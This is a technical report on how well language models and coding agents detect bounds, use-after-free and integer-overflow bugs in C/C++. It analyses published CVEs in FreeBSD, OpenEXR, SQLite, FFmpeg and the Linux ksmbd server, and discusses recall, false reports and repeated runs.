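# Bounds, lifetime and integer errors in C and C++ code: how well language models find each

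## Bounds, lifetime and integer errors, and what a reviewer must show about each

C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer. Operating systems, browsers, network services and media libraries still rely heavily on these languages, and the worst flaws in such software tend to be memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. In *What Do They Fix?*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) examined 69 public exploits against Linux and Android since 2020. The flaw was use of memory the program had already released in 38 of them, access outside an object's limits in 24, and something else in only seven. They did not count faulty integer arithmetic separately, though it often causes one of the first two kinds of flaw.

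Language models now review C and C++ code for bounds, lifetime and integer errors, and they may be better at finding some kinds than others. One hypothesis is that they reason well about object bounds but less well about lifetimes and arithmetic. Testing this requires careful definitions, because one bug can belong to two kinds.

### Pointers, allocation and free

A program's memory is a row of bytes, each with a numbered address, and a pointer is a variable that holds such an address. How much memory a program needs is often known only when it runs, for instance when it opens a picture. The program then calls `malloc(n)`, which reserves a block of `n` bytes, called a heap allocation, and returns a pointer `p` to the first byte. The heap is the region these blocks come from, and the library code that manages it is called the allocator. C++ programs mostly use `new` instead of `malloc`. When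 the program has finished with the block, it calls `free(p)`, and the allocator may then return the same bytes to the next caller. "Object" below means any piece of memory with a definite size, whether a heap allocation, a local array or a global variable.

An ordinary pointer holds only an address. It does not include the object's size or any record of whether the program has freed the object, and after `free(p)`, `p` normally contains the same address as before. By default, the compiler turns `p[i]` into an addition and a memory access without checking that the access is valid, because checking every access would slow the program and the language standards make the programmer responsible for correctness. An invalid access might crash the program, return another object's contents, overwrite them, or seem to work for years.

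### The three classes

Advisories and papers identify kinds of weakness by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). About a dozen matter here.

A *bounds error*, or spatial error, is a read or write outside the memory of the object a pointer refers to.

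```c
int read_slot(const int *table, int count, int i) {
    if (i < count)
        return table[i];     /* i = -1 passes the check */
    return 0;
}
```

An index of −1 passes the check, so the function reads the memory just before the table. Adding `i >= 0` to the condition fixes this. The example is shortened from one in MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads. MITRE's longer version has a second bug, which its suggested fix doesn't remove. When the check rejects an index, the error branch prints `array[index]` and so reads the out-of-bounds location anyway. MITRE's *CWE-787* covers out-of-bounds writes, and its simplest example stores a fourth number in an array of three.

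A *lifetime error*, or temporal error, is the use of memory after the program has freed it (use-after-free, CWE-416), or a second `free` of the same block (double-free, CWE-415).

```c
if (failed)
    free(name);
/* ... many lines later ... */
if (failed)
    log_error("request aborted", name);   /* name is gone */
```

After the first `if`, `name` is a dangling pointer. If the allocator has reused those bytes, the log will contain whatever data is now stored there. This mistake often occurs in error handling. MITRE's *CWE-416* also lists race conditions, where two threads act in the wrong order, and confusion over which part of a program should free an object.

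An *integer error* occurs when arithmetic or a conversion produces a different number from the one intended. Machine integers have a fixed width, so a 16-bit unsigned variable cannot hold a value above 65,535.

```c
size_t n = strlen(input);        /* say 65,541 */
uint16_t len = n;                /* keeps 16 bits: 5 */
char *copy = malloc(len + 1);    /* room for 6 bytes */
memcpy(copy, input, n + 1);      /* writes 65,542 */
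```

This is truncation, CWE-197. Results too large for the type are CWE-190 (overflow or wraparound), and results below its minimum are CWE-191 (underflow). Sign changes are integer errors too. In MITRE's example, a function returns −1 to signal an error, and the caller passes the result straight to `memcpy` as a length. `memcpy` takes an unsigned length, so −1 becomes a very large number.

Not every arithmetic mistake is an integer error in this sense. Another of MITRE's examples allocates room for exactly `n` pointers and then stores an end marker after the last of them. The program computes the size as written, but the programmer left out a slot for the marker, so this is a bounds error. So is a Linux networking bug that Li and colleagues describe, in which a length that included certain headers was used together with an offset that did not. Wraparound is not always a mistake either,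 since hash functions depend on it. It matters here when the result is used as a size, an index or a count that controls how memory is allocated or accessed.

### What must hold for code to be safe

| Class | Main CWE numbers | What must hold | Typical fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 125, 787 | Every access satisfies 0 ≤ offset and offset + length ≤ object size | Add or correct a check; enlarge the buffer |
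| Lifetime | 416, 415 | No path or thread ordering uses an object, or frees it again, after its free | Free later, clear the pointer, hold a lock or a reference |
| Integer | 190, 191, 197 | Every size or index computed in a machine type equals the intended number | Test the operands first, or limit them; use a wider type |

A bounds check can itself contain an integer error, because programs use fixed-width integers that can overflow. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, the obvious test, `offset + length <= size`, accepts an offset of 16 and a length of 4,294,967,288 for any buffer of eight bytes or more, because the sum wraps to 8. A safer test is `offset <= size && length <= size - offset`, where nothing can wrap. So a reviewer who sees a bounds check in the right place still has to check what types it uses.

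The burden of proof is lopsided. To report a bug, a reviewer needs one input or one ordering that breaks a condition. To call the code safe, the reviewer has to cover every access on every path. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, build their system LeanGuard around that second task. Each dangerous operation *o* creates an obligation, and the obligation stays open until some protection covers it:

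discharged(*o*) ⇔ there is a *p* in *P*ₒ such that *p* ≺ *o*

*P*ₒ is the set of protections, such as checks or pointer resets, that concern the same object and are of the right kind for that operation, and *p* ≺ *o* means that *p* covers *o*. A check covers a bounds obligation when it encloses all the memory the operation touches. A repair, such as setting the pointer to NULL or acquiring the object again, covers a lifetime obligation when it runs before the use on every path to that use. LeanGuard evaluates this on a simplified model of a function, partly by matching names, so a discharged obligation is evidence about the model rather than a proof about the running program.

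Zhao and colleagues call bounds obligations stateless and lifetime obligations stateful. A read at `table[i]` needs justifying wherever it occurs, but a read through `name` is a lifetime problem only if a `free` came before it, so the reviewer has to find that `free` first. They did not model integer errors, which seem to fall between the two because the multiplication and its types may sit on one line, while the range of values that can reach it depends on code elsewhere.

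### One bug, two classes

Consider a program that loads an uncompressed picture, with `width` and `height` stored as 32-bit unsigned numbers from the file's header.

```c
uint32_t size = width * height * 4;      /* 4 bytes per pixel */
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);
for (uint32_t row = 0; row < height; row++)
    read_row(file, pixels + (size_t)row * width * 4, width * 4);
```

Suppose the header gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,384. The first multiplication yields 2^16 × 2^14 = 2^30, which fits. Multiplying by 4 yields 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, one more than the largest number a 32-bit unsigned variable can hold. The machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which are all zero, so `size` is 0. Most allocators return a pointer even when asked for zero bytes. The loop then writes the first row, 262,144 bytes, into an object of size 0.

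OpenSSH 3.3, a remote-login program, contained the same calculation. MITRE's *CWE-190* explains that the program took a count from a network packet and multiplied it by the size of a pointer, typically four bytes at the time. With a count of 1,073,741,824 (2^30), the program allocated zero bytes, and the loop that followed wrote past the end of the allocation.

In the picture loader, the program fails inside `read_row`, and a tool watching memory would report an out-of-bounds write. Its *crash class*, the class named in that report, is bounds. The mistake is the multiplication that computes `size`, three lines earlier, so the *root-cause class* is integer. The root cause is what a correct fix repairs. A check inside the loop would prevent the out-of-bounds write but leave the program with an empty buffer for a four-gigabyte picture. Widening `size` and the multiplication to 64 bits handles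 this file but not all files, because a width and height of 2^31 each give a size of 2^64, which wraps to 0 again. A correct fix repairs the arithmetic by testing the dimensions against a limit before multiplying.

From here on, this report follows that test and labels each bug by its root-cause class, the class of the mistake that a correct fix repairs. If the crash class differs, it gives both. If a source supplies only the crash report, the label is the crash class and the root cause is unknown.

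MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* likewise asks people who write CVE records, the public entries for individual vulnerabilities, to name the underlying weakness rather than the impact. It acknowledges that the field does not yet do this accurately at scale. Chains like the one above have their own entry, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow", but MITRE's *CWE-680* discourages its use for real vulnerabilities because labelling each link separately is more precise. Version 4.19 allowed analysts to use the entry for out-of-bounds writes outright, but the newer text, reproduced in *CWE-787* from the public vulnerability database GCVE, calls for review and for examining the errors that led to the write.

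Labelling is still inconsistent. A September 2026 record in GCVE describes a bug in MKVToolNix, a set of tools for video files, in which 32-bit wraparound led to an undersized allocation and then a heap overflow. The record's only label is the discouraged CWE-680. Another 2026 record in GCVE describes a bug in rapidcsv, a C++ library for reading tables, in which a huge index could wrap to a negative offset and point before the start of the data. That record has both CWE-190 and CWE-787. Counting by label therefore puts these two closely related bugs in different categories.

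MITRE treats use-after-free as always the result of some earlier mistake, such as a race or unclear ownership. Those mistakes count as lifetime errors because they are failures to keep track of when an object may be used, and repairing them restores the lifetime condition. The exception is a chain that starts in arithmetic, which is an integer error even though the crash is a lifetime failure. MITRE lists one such chain under both CWE-190 and CWE-416. Such a chain can start when a reference count, the running total of users an object has, wraps round to zero and the program frees an object that other code still needs.

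### Reading, running and scoring

In a *single reading*, a model receives a function or a file and judges it from that text alone. An *agent* is a language model that can search files, run commands and use the results over many steps. It can look up which code calls a function, or find the line in another file that frees an object. If its tools allow, it can also compile the program and run it on a test input.

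A verdict from either is still a hypothesis. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates code review, which produces hypotheses, from confirmation, which tests them by running the program. The review stage is allowed to flag too much code because confirmation can discard false reports but cannot recover a bug that review missed. Confirmation needs a *test harness*, a small program that feeds an input to the code under test, and a *sanitizer*, a set of checks compiled into the program that stop it and report an error when it breaks a memory or arithmetic rule. An input that makes the sanitizer report the suspected bug is a *proof of vulnerability*, or PoV, which some papers call a proof of concept.

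A PoV shows that something is wrong but doesn't establish the root-cause class, because a sanitizer reports the condition at the point of failure rather than the mistake that caused it, and each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error. Failure to build a PoV is weak evidence that the code has no error, since the right input may be hard to construct.

*Recall* is the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds. The *false-positive rate* here is the share of reported bugs that are not real or that nobody can reproduce, though statisticians usually use the term for the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every function has perfect recall, and one who reports a single obvious bug may have no false positives.

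### Why lifetime and integer errors might be harder, and why they might not

The testable hypothesis is that the same model has lower recall on lifetime and integer errors than on bounds errors when it has the same access to the code and a similar false-positive rate.

Lifetime errors can be hard to see because the `free` and the later use may be in different functions, linked by a call whose name doesn't show that it releases anything. Zhao and colleagues describe such a case in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code, CVE-2021-3640. The function `sco_sock_sendmsg` locks a socket, calls another function to copy and send the user's message, and then unlocks the socket. The socket object can become invalid during the copy, so the unlock may use an object that is gone. The fix copies the message before taking the lock. Zhao and colleagues gave the function to the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a single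 reading, and to two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which ran on the same model and had access to the whole repository. All three called the function safe in all three runs, reasoning that unlocking does not free memory. That is true, but the socket may already be invalid when the unlock uses it.

Several pointers may also point to the same object. After `free(u); u = NULL;`, `session->user` still dangles if it holds the address that was freed. The order in which statements run also matters, and with threads or callbacks it may differ from their order in the source.

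For an integer error, a reviewer must work out the exact values at which the arithmetic goes wrong. In the picture loader, a width of 65,535 gives the correct size of 4,294,901,760 bytes, but at a width of 65,536 the size wraps to 0. A reviewer who reasons that the buffer is large enough for ordinary pictures will be right about nearly every input but will miss this error.

There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Many of these errors have recognisable forms, such as a multiplication inside a call to `malloc`, or a `free` in an error branch that does not return. Li and colleagues observe that fixes have familiar forms too, such as a new bounds check, a recalculated size or a cleared pointer. Integer types are explicit in C, so a reviewer who sees `uint32_t` in a declaration knows exactly where wraparound begins, and an agent that can run commands can use them to do the arithmetic.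 It is usually harder to work out which values an attacker can supply, but a reviewer has to do that for bounds errors as well. Bounds errors, like lifetime errors, can also depend on distant code. A function that receives a bare pointer gives no clue to the buffer's size, which the caller or the caller's caller decided. Li and colleagues found that the evidence for telling bounds fixes from lifetime fixes often lies well beyond the changed lines, for both classes.

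Zhao and colleagues found lower recall on lifetime errors than on bounds errors. Across the single reading and the two agents, recall was 0.64 to 0.74 on out-of-bounds reads and 0.58 to 0.60 on classic buffer overflows, but 0.26 to 0.48 on use-after-free and 0.21 to 0.30 on double-free. Part of this gap reflects how readily Claude Code, one of the agents, raised an alarm rather than how well it reasoned. About 34% of its reports of out-of-bounds reads were wrong, against 17% for use-after-free. In test sets split roughly evenly between vulnerable and sound functions, it classified 72% correctly for use-after-free and 65% for out-of-bounds reads. Double-free is stronger evidence that lifetime errors are harder. Only 8% of Claude Code's double-free reports were wrong, but it missed nearly four bugs in five, and its overall accuracy was 61%, lower than for out-of-bounds reads.

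## Reviewing code for out-of-bounds reads and writes

A reviewer looking for bounds errors tries to show that each memory access stays inside its object. The five steps are to find the access, find the object's size, trace where the index or length comes from, look for a check that covers every path, and decide whether outside input can get past that check. A bug that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the FreeBSD operating system in 2026 illustrates all five steps, two of which require reading code outside the function that contains the bug.

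### The five steps on a FreeBSD function

FreeBSD's network file server can authenticate requests with a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS. To verify the signature on a request, the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` rebuilds the request's header in a local array. Before the fix, the code looked like this, in shortened form:

```c
int32_t rpchdr[128 / sizeof(int32_t)];      /* 128 bytes */
int32_t *buf = rpchdr;
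/* ... writes eight header fields, 4 bytes each, advancing buf ... */
if (oa->oa_length) {
    memcpy((caddr_t)buf, oa->oa_base, oa->oa_length);
```

The access to examine is the `memcpy` of `oa_length` bytes to `buf`. A model can list a file's accesses without reading other files, since each is an array index, a read or write through a pointer, or a call to a copying function. In a large program, deciding which files to read is harder. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started separate agents on individual files, highest ratings first. The REVELIO system of Hou and colleagues reads every source file instead. A conventional parser first marks the parameters that a function seems never to check. An inexpensive model then summarises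 the file, trying to account for every line, before it looks for bugs.

The model next needs the object's size. The array has 128 bytes and the header fields have used 32, which leaves 96. Here the array is declared in the same function. For a bare pointer, the model would need to see the caller, and for a structure field it would need the type definition, which may be in another file.

The length comes from the network packet, but to learn that, a reviewer has to find `xdr_callmsg`, the function in another file that decodes incoming messages. In code that parses files, the reviewer also needs to know the parser's state, meaning what the program has already read and what it decided as a result.

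`xdr_callmsg` also contains the only check on the length. According to the finder's report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, it rejects anything above 400 bytes. A check protects an access only if it uses the right limit, runs before the access on every path, and runs after the value last changes. This check uses a general limit on authentication data, which is too high for this array. With a length of 400, the copy continues 400 − 96 = 304 bytes past the end of the array.

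The remaining question is who can supply the bad value. Hou and colleagues have their model decide whether it can come from outside input such as a file or packet, only from a programmer who calls the function incorrectly, or not at all. They discard all reports except those in the first category. In the FreeBSD example, the value comes from outside input, and the sender doesn't have to authenticate because the copy happens before the signature check.

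FreeBSD (2026) announced the bug, CVE-2026-4747, in a security advisory on 26 March. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and lists all supported versions as affected. The code dates from 2008. Johnston (2026) fixed the bug in *rpcsec_gss* by rejecting any length above `sizeof(rpchdr) - 8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT`, which is 96 bytes. Anthropic had suggested enlarging the array to fit 400 bytes. Either change restores the bounds condition, so the root cause is a bounds error. The fix rejects lengths from 97 to 400 bytes, which the larger array would have accepted.

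### A missing length check in OpenEXR

OpenEXR is a library for reading and writing an image format that the film industry uses. A file can contain an ID manifest, a table of readable names for the numeric IDs in the image. To save space, each entry stores the number of leading characters it shares with the previous name, followed by the rest of the name. After `forest/oak_01`, the entry for `forest/oak_02` would be the number 12 and the character `2`. The number takes one byte if the previous name is at most 255 bytes long, and two bytes otherwise.

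Hou and colleagues found an out-of-bounds read, CVE-2026-42216, in the function that decodes these entries, `IDManifest::init()`. In simplified form, with `prev` for the previous entry and `cur` for the current one, it does this:

```cpp
if (prev.size() > 255)
    common = (cur[0] << 8) + cur[1];    /* two-byte number */
else
    common = cur[0];                    /* one-byte number */
```

The code reads `[0]` and `[1]` of the current entry, `cur`, whose length depends on the file. The only check is on the previous entry, `prev`. That check determines how many bytes the program will read, but nothing ensures that `cur` has that many. If an empty entry follows a 300-byte name, the program reads past the end of the empty entry. The fix is to check that `cur` has enough bytes before reading them.

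Hou and colleagues say both branches are wrong, while NVD's *CVE 2026 42216*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes only the two-byte case. The type of the entries may explain the difference. If they are ordinary C++ strings, the language guarantees that reading the position just after the last character returns a zero byte, so reading `[0]` from an empty string is legal but reading `[1]` is not. If they are plain vectors of bytes, both branches are wrong. A reviewer who cannot see the type definition can't tell whether one branch or both are wrong.

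The two sources also differ on the bug's age. Hou and colleagues write that it was present for ten years. That looks too long, because NVD lists affected versions only from 3.0.0, and according to OpenEXR, version 3 introduced the manifest as a standard attribute. The bug is fixed in versions 3.2.9, 3.3.11 and 3.4.11.

### Why fuzzing missed it and a reader can see it

OpenEXR had spent six years in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code that earlier inputs did not, then alters it further.

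Such a fuzzer could in principle have found the OpenEXR bug. But Hou and colleagues point out that the input has to pass every check between the test harness and `IDManifest::init()`, pass the manifest's own structure and range checks, and contain a name longer than 255 bytes directly followed by an entry that is too short. The manifest is also compressed inside the file, and many random changes probably corrupt the compressed data, so the program never reaches the decoding code.

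Coverage gives a fuzzer little help with the final step. The fuzzer gains coverage when it produces a long name and reaches the two-byte branch. After that, an input with a short next entry runs the same lines as an input with a normal one until the moment of failure, because the programmer left out the check that would have created a new branch.

The code tests the size of one entry and then, within a few lines, reads from another. To find the bug, a reader only has to notice that nothing tests the second size. A conventional static analyser, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns, can also flag the unchecked `[1]`. But Hou and colleagues note that large programs contain many unchecked accesses that look just like it, and working out which ones matter takes a lot of work. The model connected this access to the rule that makes the decoder expect two bytes, which gave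 a specific reason to suspect it. REVELIO then confirmed the bug by running the program.

### The SQLite find of 2024

The first well-known find of this type came when models were much weaker. Big Sleep, an agent that Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind developed, found a bug in the database engine SQLite while running on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team reported the bug in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

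SQLite records each condition in a query in a structure with a field called `iColumn`. This normally contains a column number, but −1 means the row's ID. The function `seriesBestIndex` did not allow for that special value:

```c
int aIdx[7];
/* ... */
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;  /* -1 - 1 = -2 */
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );
/* ... */
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

For a condition on the row ID, the function writes to position −2 of the array. The subtraction gives the result a programmer would expect, so this is a bounds error and not an integer error. The assertion tests the correct condition, but developers usually leave assertions out of release builds, and SQLite's release build did not have this one. A reviewer who counts an assertion as a check therefore needs to know whether the release build includes it.

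The agent found this bug by running tests as well as reading the code. The team gave it a recent change to SQLite and asked for related bugs that might remain. Its first suspicion was vague and concerned other functions. Its first test failed because the build lacked an extension it needed, so the agent searched the source for a built-in table type to use instead. The new test hit the assertion in `seriesBestIndex`. The agent explained the role of −1 clearly only after the program had stopped there. Google Project Zero compared the process to that of a human researcher who begins with one idea and ends up reproducing a slightly different bug.

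Fuzzing had missed this bug because the OSS-Fuzz harness did not include the extension that contains `seriesBestIndex`, and another harness had an older version of the function without the bug. Google Project Zero then ran a fuzzer on a suitable build for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find it. Even so, the team thought at the time that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

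### Where bounds review goes wrong

The FreeBSD bug shows how a check in another function can mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who sees that `xdr_callmsg` rejects lengths over 400 bytes may conclude that the copy is safe. One who never looks at that function may correctly report an overflow, but for the wrong reason, believing that the length is unlimited. To get both the verdict and the reason right, the reviewer has to compare the 400-byte limit with the 96 bytes available in the array.

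A wrong bounds check can look much like a correct one. A Fedora Linux patch for very similar code in the authentication software Kerberos allows the copy when `oa_length <= sizeof(rpchdr)`. But the function has already written header fields at the start of the array, so a copy as long as the whole array runs past the end. FreeBSD's fix avoids this by subtracting the header's size from the array's size before comparing.

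A bounds check must also come at the right point in the code. Certner (2025) fixed several out-of-bounds reads in *sys/rpc*, another part of FreeBSD's network code, where the existing check came too late and relied on data that earlier out-of-bounds reads might already have made wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux bug, found by a fuzzer in 2024, where the check came too early. The code checked that a network address was within the permitted range, then applied a mask that could round the address down below it. After the rounding, the code tested the upper limit again but not the lower one. A reviewer who looks only for a comparison near the access could accept all of these bugs.

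Some decoders rely on conditions that files normally meet but don't have to. The OpenEXR decoder depended on the prefix bytes, which a correctly written file always includes. Carlini and colleagues report a subtler case that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. In H.264 video, each frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of 16-bit numbers that records which slice each block of pixels belongs to, with 65,535 meaning none. The slice counter is a 32-bit integer, and the code sets no upper limit on it. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, but a file with 65,536 slices in one frame contains a slice numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of that slice and writes out of bounds.

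This bug had been reachable since the code was reorganised in 2010. Whether it counts as an integer error is debatable, because 65,535 fits in 16 bits and the program does not truncate it, but a table of wider integers would also prevent the collision in practice. A reviewer can miss this kind of bug by assuming that all files are normal. A model that knows a format well may be especially prone to this, because it can assume a rule it remembers even though the code never enforces it.

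Reviewers also report safe code as unsafe. Consider a helper function:

```c
static void put_id(uint8_t *out, uint32_t id) {
    memcpy(out, &id, 4);
}
```

Nothing in the function shows that `out` has room for four bytes. If every caller passes a 64-byte array, the function is safe, but a model can't determine that from these lines alone. Giving the model the callers removes this type of mistake only if the model reads all of them.

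For this reason, Hou and colleagues review each suspected bug a second time before they run anything. A model with access to the whole repository rejects the bug if no entry point reaches the code, if an earlier check always prevents the problem, if the required conditions cannot all be true together, or if the first model misread the code. It keeps any suspected bug that it cannot disprove.

Without an enforced process, false reports are common. Hou and colleagues asked three general coding agents to find and confirm memory errors in 100 programs. Of the bugs the agents claimed, 28% of Sorcar's, 49% of Claude Code's and 60% of Codex's were invalid. These figures cover all memory errors and include claims for which the agent's test input didn't work, so some of the rejected bugs may have been real. Claude Code's results in the tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that bounds errors may be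 especially prone to false reports. A possible reason is that unchecked accesses are very common in C, and what makes most of them safe is often written elsewhere.

### Are the remaining bounds errors simple?

The FreeBSD bug that Carlini and colleagues found, a copy of up to 400 bytes into 96 bytes of space, is close to a textbook example. It fits poorly with their argument that people have already found almost all the trivial bugs in heavily audited software, so the remaining ones are hard to find almost by definition. Carlini was about 99% sure of the bug but uneasy, because it seemed plain enough that someone would have caught it, according to an email to FreeBSD's developers that Anthropic later published. Twelve years before the FreeBSD fix, Dickson (2014), in *Avoid buffer overruns by allocating buffer in svcauth_gss_validate()*, had dealt with the problem in another library's version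 of the function by replacing a 128-byte array of the same name.

Several of these bugs seem to have survived because the code received little attention. The SQLite function was missing from the main fuzzing setup, and the FreeBSD code is in a kernel module that many systems never load. Mistakes like these are easy to understand once someone points to the line, but finding the line can take a lot of work. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of FreeBSD kernel files over several hours, and in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), some models missed the bug when given the complete file but recognised it when given only the faulty function. The FFmpeg bug is harder to understand, because even a reviewer looking at the right line would have to connect a reserved value, the width of a table and an unlimited counter.

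These cases show that difficulty varies greatly among bounds errors, so a model's recall on them will depend heavily on whether a test contains bugs like OpenEXR's, where the evidence is within a few lines, or bugs like FFmpeg's. The cases cannot show what share of the remaining bounds errors is simple, because finders choose which bugs to describe and nobody knows which bugs the models missed. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues could discuss fewer than 1% of the bugs they had found, because developers had not yet fixed the others.

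## Reviewing code for use-after-free and double-free

A reviewer can check a bounds condition by starting at a memory access and working outwards. Lifetime errors are easier to find by starting where the program releases memory and checking what could still reach that memory afterwards.

### From each free to every later use

The review begins with a list of allocations and frees. Searching for the word `free` isn't enough, because many functions that release memory have other names. Zhao and colleagues compiled a list of such functions for their system LeanGuard. It includes the Linux function `kref_put`, which gives up one reference to an object and triggers its release if no references remain. It also includes `pskb_expand_head`, which can move a network packet's data to a new block and free the old one, leaving any pointer into the old block dangling.

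The reviewer then works out which part of the program owns each object, meaning which part must free it. C has no notation for ownership, so the reviewer infers it from comments, function names, and what each function does on success and on failure.

Finding every other pointer to the object is often the most laborious part, since some pointers don't look like references to anything that could disappear:

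```cpp
Entry *e = table.find(key);    /* points into the table */
int v = compute(node);         /* may add to the same table */
e->value = v;                  /* e may now dangle */
```

When a hash table fills up, adding an entry can move the whole table to a larger block and free the old one. These three lines contain no `free`, so a reviewer has to read `compute` and everything it calls to learn that it can change the table. Firefox had a bug of this type, CVE-2026-24869. In the public bug report, a Mozilla engineer explained that the called function left the current entry alone but could modify the table for other parts of the page. The reviewers knew of this danger when they approved the code but still missed it, perhaps because of how the code was laid out. The engineer proposed looking the entry up again after the call.

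The reviewer next checks error and cleanup paths, because programmers test them least and they contain many of the frees. Finally, the reviewer considers what other code could run between any two lines. A callback, a function that one part of a program registers for another part to call later, can free an object while its caller is still using it. If the program counts references, it should take one for each pointer it stores, and the reviewer follows up on any stored pointer without one. If the program has several threads, the reviewer has to check whether a lock stops one thread from freeing an object while another is using it.

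### A double-free in cleanup code

C functions often put their cleanup code at the end, under a label that error branches jump to.

```c
int load_settings(FILE *f) {
    int err = -1;
    char *buf = malloc(4096);
    if (!buf)
        return -1;
    if (read_header(f, buf) < 0) {
        free(buf);
        goto out;
    }
    err = parse_settings(f, buf);
out:
    free(buf);
    return err;
}
```

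If `read_header` succeeds, the function frees `buf` once. If `read_header` fails, the error branch frees `buf` and jumps to `out`, where the function frees it again. The cleanup code owns the buffer, so the best fix is to delete the `free` in the error branch. Setting `buf = NULL` after that `free` would also work, because `free(NULL)` does nothing, but two places in the code would still be responsible for freeing the same buffer.

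This bug is much harder to see if `read_header` itself frees the buffer when it fails and the error branch contains only `goto out`. Nothing in `load_settings` then looks wrong. A model given only `load_settings` can't check what `read_header` does on failure, and most functions that fill a buffer don't free it, so the natural guess is that the code is safe.

### OpenAI's o3 and the kernel's file server

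In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reported an early test of how well a model could follow such paths in real code. The target was ksmbd, a server inside the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. Heelan had already found a use-after-free there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, in the code that logs users in through the Kerberos authentication system. In simplified form:

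```c
if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);                 /* old record */
if (ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(sess, ...) != 0)     /* new record? */
    return -EINVAL;
```

If the client already has a valid session, the code frees the old user record and relies on the authentication call to store a new one. Some failure paths don't, so `sess->user` still points to the freed record and other code can use it. To find the bug, a reviewer has to work out how a session can already be valid at this point, which paths leave the pointer unchanged, and what code later reads it. Heelan estimated that explaining the whole path to a colleague would take ten minutes.

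Heelan had o3, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, read about 3,300 lines of code in a single pass, without tools. These included the function that handles session setup, everything it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. The prompt asked specifically for use-after-free bugs and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. Naming the bug type favoured the model, as did the call depth, which Heelan chose because the bug required it.

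In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug eight times and reported no bugs 66 times. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, possibly because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all SMB commands at once, about 12,000 lines. It found the Kerberos bug in only one run of 100. But the output of another run described a bug that Heelan didn't know about, in the function that logs a user off:

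```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);
/* ... */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

This bug became CVE-2025-37899. SMB lets two connections share one session, and the logoff function waits only for requests on its own connection to finish, so a thread serving the other connection may still be using `sess->user` when the function frees it. That thread's reference to the session keeps the session object alive, but the user record has no reference count of its own. The model found the known bug less often when it was shown more code, but a selection built around session setup would not normally have included the logoff function.

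The report also showed that Heelan's own proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. Heelan had suggested setting `sess->user` to NULL after freeing it. The logoff function already did this and was still unsafe, because another thread can use the pointer between the free and the assignment. A sound fix has to keep the record alive until every connection has finished using it. Heelan went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug and found that some recommended the same inadequate fix, while others explained why it would fail.

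The bug was new, but similar races in ksmbd had already been reported. The Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session User Object Race Condition Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) describes missing locks between the logoff command and a command that queries file information. A second advisory from the same day, *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes the same problem between session setup and logoff. Both may have been in o3's training data. If so, o3 could have learned from them what kind of bug to look for, though not where the remaining one was.

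### What repetition buys

If one run finds a bug with probability *p* and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run independently has an 8% chance of finding the bug, ten runs have about a 57% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Reaching a 95% chance takes about 36 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.92 ≈ 35.9). At o3's 1% rate on the larger selection, it takes about 300.

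It is fair to treat repeated runs on one bug with one prompt as independent, because each run starts afresh. The 8% success rate is less certain, because eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. A 95% chance of finding the bug at least once could therefore take from 19 to 72 runs. The rate also applies only to this bug and this selection of code, and someone looking for an unknown bug doesn't know its rate. Sonnet 3.5 found the bug in none of its 100 runs, which could mean that more runs would never help or that its true rate was above zero but below about 3%.

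More runs also produce more false reports. At the rates in the smaller test, 36 runs would produce about ten false reports and three correct ones, and someone would have to tell them apart. For the larger search, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

### Choosing the code before the model reads it

Asking a model a narrower question can work better than repeating the same one. A few months after Heelan's post, *slice*, by the pseudonymous researcher noperator, described a tool that uses static analysis to select suspicious pairs of lines and has a model judge only those. The tool doesn't need to compile the program.

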